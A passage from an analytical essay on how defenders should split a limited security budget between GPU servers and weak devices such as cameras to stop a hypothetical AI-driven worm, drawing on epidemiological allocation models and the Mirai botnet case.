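Defenders should therefore disconnect all the captured GPU servers at the same time and reconnect each one only after securing it. A team that can secure ten servers a day needs eight days to secure the 80 that had to be safe in the hypothetical network above. A botnet takedown that gave this team only a few hours would not help. But the team controls its own servers and can keep them offline for eight days if the organisation can manage without them.

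Defenders also need to decide in advance how they will measure whether the removal worked. The best measure is the number of new infections, which should fall to zero if the worm needed the GPU hosts to spread and defenders have removed them all. A count of attacks is less useful because an AI worm might do no visible damage while it spreads, so the count could be zero both before and after the operation. A count of infected devices could stay high even after a successful removal, because cameras that can no longer attack will still have the worm on them. Defenders will have to track new infections for a while. The Toronto worm needed days to spread through even a small network, so a weekend without new infections would be only weak evidence that the removal worked.

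## Splitting a limited budget between the two

Securing a server usually takes more work than securing a camera, so a plan that covers fewer machines can still cost more. This example uses invented prices of $2,000 to protect each GPU server and $50 to protect each camera, on an invented network of 10,000 hosts. Guan and colleagues note that a worm's spread on real networks will also depend on how common GPU hosts are, how quickly the worm reaches them and how often it can retry.

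| Plan | Servers protected | Cameras protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 80 | 0 | $160,000 |
| The same share of each | 52 | 5,123 | $360,150 |
| Cameras only | 0 | 8,958 | $447,900 |

The servers-only plan is cheaper than the cameras-only plan until protecting a server costs about $5,600, or 112 times as much as protecting a camera.

Near the break-even price, splitting the budget between servers and cameras is the worst choice. At $5,600 per server, protecting only servers or only cameras costs about $448,000, while protecting the same share of each costs about $547,000. Most of this worm's spread runs from a server to cameras and back to another server. Protecting all the servers prevents every one of these round trips, while protecting half the servers and half the cameras leaves a quarter of them possible.

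### The last few servers

In practice, the money and time required vary by machine. A server in the server room might cost $500, while a forgotten workstation in a research lab might take days to find and longer to negotiate over.

If the team can secure only 78 servers, it has to spend $16,300 protecting 326 cameras to make up for the missing two. Securing each of those two servers would therefore be worth up to $8,150, well above the $5,600 break-even price. If the team can secure only 60, it also has to protect 3,995 cameras, and the total cost doubles to about $320,000.

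*Optimal Resource Allocation for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (Preciado, Zargham and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between prevention, which makes a machine harder to infect, and cure, which shortens an infection. The method suits cases like this one because each machine can have its own price and connections. It can also find the smallest budget that makes an outbreak shrink at a chosen speed.

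They tried it on a hypothetical pandemic spreading among 56 of the world's busiest airports. In the cheapest plan that worked, airports that received fewer than 5 million passengers a year from the others got nothing. Those that received 5 to 8 million got only cure, and busier ones got both. With 50% more money, every airport got some cure. Busier airports generally got more, but some airports got more than others that were more central to the network.

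The airport plan spreads money more widely than the server example, partly because Preciado and colleagues assumed that each extra dollar spent at an airport achieves less than the one before. A company could follow the same pattern by hardening its GPU servers and preparing to clean them quickly, while preparing only to disconnect most of its cameras.

### Protection that sometimes fails

So far, every protected machine has been safe. Fine, Eames and Heymann, in *Herd Immunity*, give the correction that epidemiologists use for an imperfect vaccine. For servers it becomes

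share of servers to cover = (1 − 1/T_G) / E

where E is the share of covered servers on which the protection works. The plan needs 79.2% of servers to be safe. If hardening works on 90% of them, the team has to cover 88 servers, which costs $176,000.

If hardening works on only 75% of servers, the formula gives a required coverage of 106%, so treating every server isn't enough. Treating them all costs $200,000 and leaves T_G at 1.2. To bring it down to 1, about 11% of the cameras must also be safe. That means 1,100 cameras at a cost of $55,000, for a total of $255,000. If the camera fix also works only 75% of the time, the team has to treat 1,467 cameras, and the total rises to about $273,000.

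Unreliable fixes hurt the cameras-only plan much more. The plan works only if 90.5% of cameras are safe, so a fix that works on 75% of them is not enough, however large the budget.

Securing the servers more carefully might cost less than adding cameras. If having a second engineer check each server raised the success rate from 75% to 80%, the team could pay up to $550 per server for the check and spend no more than $255,000. This assumes failures are independent. If the same wrong firewall setting goes onto every server, all of them fail together, and buying more of the same protection doesn't help.

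For some devices, the required coverage can't be achieved. Masterson, Lobel and colleagues (2018) applied the same formula to Ebola in *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*. With an R of 4 and a vaccine that protects 90% of recipients, health workers would have to vaccinate 83% of the population. In one trial, health workers vaccinated only 5,837 of 11,841 patients' contacts. Masterson and colleagues conclude that outbreak control will depend on finding and isolating cases, with the vaccine going mainly to health-care workers and perhaps patients' contacts. Isolation is also the fallback for cameras that no longer get updates.

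Fine and colleagues also warn managers against trusting an exact threshold, because it comes from assumptions that greatly simplify real populations. They recommend aiming for full coverage even though nobody achieves it. In the invented network, some extra margin of safety costs little. With 80 servers safe, the plan works only if k_LL, the number of other cameras each infected camera infects, is below about 0.52. Securing another 15 servers costs $30,000 and raises that limit to about 0.89. Spending the same amount on 600 cameras would raise it only to 0.59.

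### When cameras can spread the worm alone

If k_LL is 1.2, the team has to protect all 100 servers plus 1,651 cameras, which costs $282,550. Protecting only cameras would require covering 9,017 of them, at a cost of about $451,000, so protecting the servers still saves money even though it can't end the outbreak by itself.

Securing servers is also the better use of a budget too small to stop the worm. With $200,000, the team could secure every server and lower R from 2.43 to 1.2. If it spent the money on 4,000 cameras instead, R would fall only to 1.85.

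The advantage of securing the servers shrinks as cameras become better at spreading the worm. At a k_LL of 1.2, the break-even price of a server is about $3,700, down from $5,600. Once k_LL passes about 2.05, the cameras-only plan is cheaper even with servers at $2,000. By then the team has to protect more than half the cameras even if it secures the servers, and protecting the rest costs less than securing the server room.

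### Important-looking machines can be a waste of money

These results depend on knowing which way infections travel. *Worst-Case Scenarios for Greedy, Centrality-Based Network Protection Strategies* (Zargham and Preciado, 2014) describes an office with three administrators and six other workers. The administrators can open files on all the workers' computers, but the workers can't open files on the administrators' computers. A computer catches the virus when its user opens a file on an infected one.

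Spending the whole budget on the administrators' computers doesn't slow the outbreak's growth. These computers have the most connections and are the most likely to catch the virus, but they can't pass it on. Spreading the same budget evenly over the six workers' computers ends the outbreak. In a messier version of the office, ranking computers by connections in both directions achieved 93% of the best possible result, while ranking them by outgoing connections alone achieved nothing.

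A GPU server could be in the administrators' position if the worm can infect it but can't spread from it to any camera, and no camera can use the server's model. Protecting that server helps its owner but does little for the rest of the network.

Defenders who can't calculate the best plan can make one purchase at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the worm's growth most. In simulations from *Optimal Vaccine Allocation to Control Epidemic Outbreaks in Arbitrary Networks* (2013), this approach came within 10% of the theoretical best and did better than ranking hosts by their connections.

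The team could also spend part of the budget on a barrier between machines. *Traffic Control for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (2013) extends the airport method to limits on traffic. In the original invented network, where k_LL is 0.5, a firewall that blocked half the infections from cameras to servers would lower T_G from 4.8 to 2.8. The team would then have to secure 65 servers instead of 80, so the firewall would be worth up to $30,000.

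### One site or both?

An organisation with several sites also has to decide whether to share its budget among them. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* (Keeling and Shattock, 2012) examines how to divide a limited vaccine stock between separate populations so that the fewest people catch the disease. It finds that the best policy is often to vaccinate one population and give another none.

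Their formula can be applied to two office networks that aren't connected to each other, one with 1,000 hosts and the other with 2,000. All the hosts are alike, and R is 2 in both networks.

| Where the fixes go | Hosts infected with 500 fixes | Hosts infected with 1,000 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Small site first, up to half its hosts, then the large site | 1,594 | 874 |
| Large site only | 1,671 | 797 |
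| The same share of each site | 1,689 | 909 |

With 500 fixes, the team can make the small site safe, so they are best used there. With 1,000, it can make the large site safe, and the best plan switches abruptly to giving the small site none. Sharing the fixes equally is the worst option in both columns. *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* likewise cites several earlier studies in which dividing vaccine in proportion to population size was rarely optimal.

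Keeling and Shattock call the all-or-nothing policy arguably unethical. In more realistic models, the best policy also moves towards an even split as the two populations infect each other more. Most companies' sites share some systems, so the case for abandoning one is weaker than the table suggests.

### Who pays and who benefits

A hospital that owns both the servers and the cameras can compare the plans and choose the cheaper one. On the wider internet, thousands of people own the cameras, and securing a camera mostly benefits people other than its owner.

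In September 2016, a botnet of 24,000 devices infected with Mirai knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners about $324,000 in electricity and bandwidth, or $13.50 each (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). Krebs thinks that is too high, since most people don't pay for extra traffic. The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars, while the company that had been protecting the site for free estimated that continuing would have cost millions.

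An owner has little reason to spend $50 to prevent a $13.50 loss that might never happen. Securing all 24,000 devices at that price would have cost $1.2 million, probably less than defending the site. But nobody could have known beforehand which of Mirai's more than 600,000 devices the attacker would use, and securing them all would have cost $30 million. Manufacturers have little reason to pay either, because the cost of a breach falls on device owners and third parties, as the Internet Society's *The Economics of Trust* points out.

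Owners of GPU servers have more at stake, because a server running a worm's reasoning isn't doing the work they bought it for. But they don't bear the harm to the cameras their servers help infect, so they will still tend to spend too little on security.

Protecting some servers can also discourage the owners of others from protecting theirs. If each of the 100 servers belonged to a different company and 80 companies had secured theirs, the other 20 would gain little by paying $2,000, and every company would prefer to be among those 20. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) describes this effect for anti-malware software. Fine and colleagues describe it for vaccines, where uptake has fallen in several countries after a disease became rare and the media raised fears about the vaccine. In the model from *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*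 (2008), improving a security product can reduce the number of people who adopt it, presumably because each user then protects the others better.

Internet providers sometimes have their own reasons to pay to clean customers' infected devices. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) quoted a Netscout engineer who said that attacks of more than 1.5 terabits per second from these devices had disrupted several broadband companies. Earlier that month, KrebsOnSecurity had reported that this traffic can also slow the connections of customers whose devices aren't infected. But an AI worm that only exchanges text with a distant GPU would use very little bandwidth, so providers might not notice it, let alone pay to remove it.

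Public money and regulation will probably do the most good on weak devices, even where GPU servers are the better technical target, because almost nobody can justify paying to secure a stranger's camera. Companies can already justify securing their own servers.

### Where to start and when to switch

| Situation | Spend first on | Sign that effort should move | Move it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing, with no evidence that weak devices can spread the worm alone | Nearly all GPU hosts | A published test in which weak devices spread a worm using only models they can run themselves | Weak devices, starting with the easiest to infect |
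| Preparing, but many GPU hosts are missing from the list or belong to others | Finding them, and blocking traffic between them and weak devices | The next GPU host costs more than the weak devices it would replace | Weak devices |
| Active outbreak that depends on GPU hosts | Disconnecting all of them at once | Low-power infections still growing after the GPU hosts are cleared | Any GPU host the team has missed, then weak devices |
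| Active outbreak among weak devices alone | Disconnecting infected devices | Devices catching the worm again after cleaning | Closing the holes, or removing devices that have no fix |

During an outbreak, the number of machines defenders have removed is a poor sign of progress. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that only 9% of known command server addresses for the Aisuru botnet were still active after the seizures of March 2026. But total reported Aisuru infrastructure more than doubled from its level before the operation.

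The number of new infections is a better guide, and it also shows whether the worm can keep spreading among cameras without the servers. Suppose 200 cameras have just caught the worm when the team takes every GPU server offline. If k_LL is 0.5, those cameras will infect about 100 more, and the next round will add about 50. If k_LL is 1.2, the two rounds will add about 240 and then 288. Two rounds are enough to tell these cases apart if the team can count new infections and knows roughly how long a round lasts. A k_LL of 0.95 would be much harder to distinguish from 1.05, and the team might have to start protecting cameras before it knew whether it needed to.
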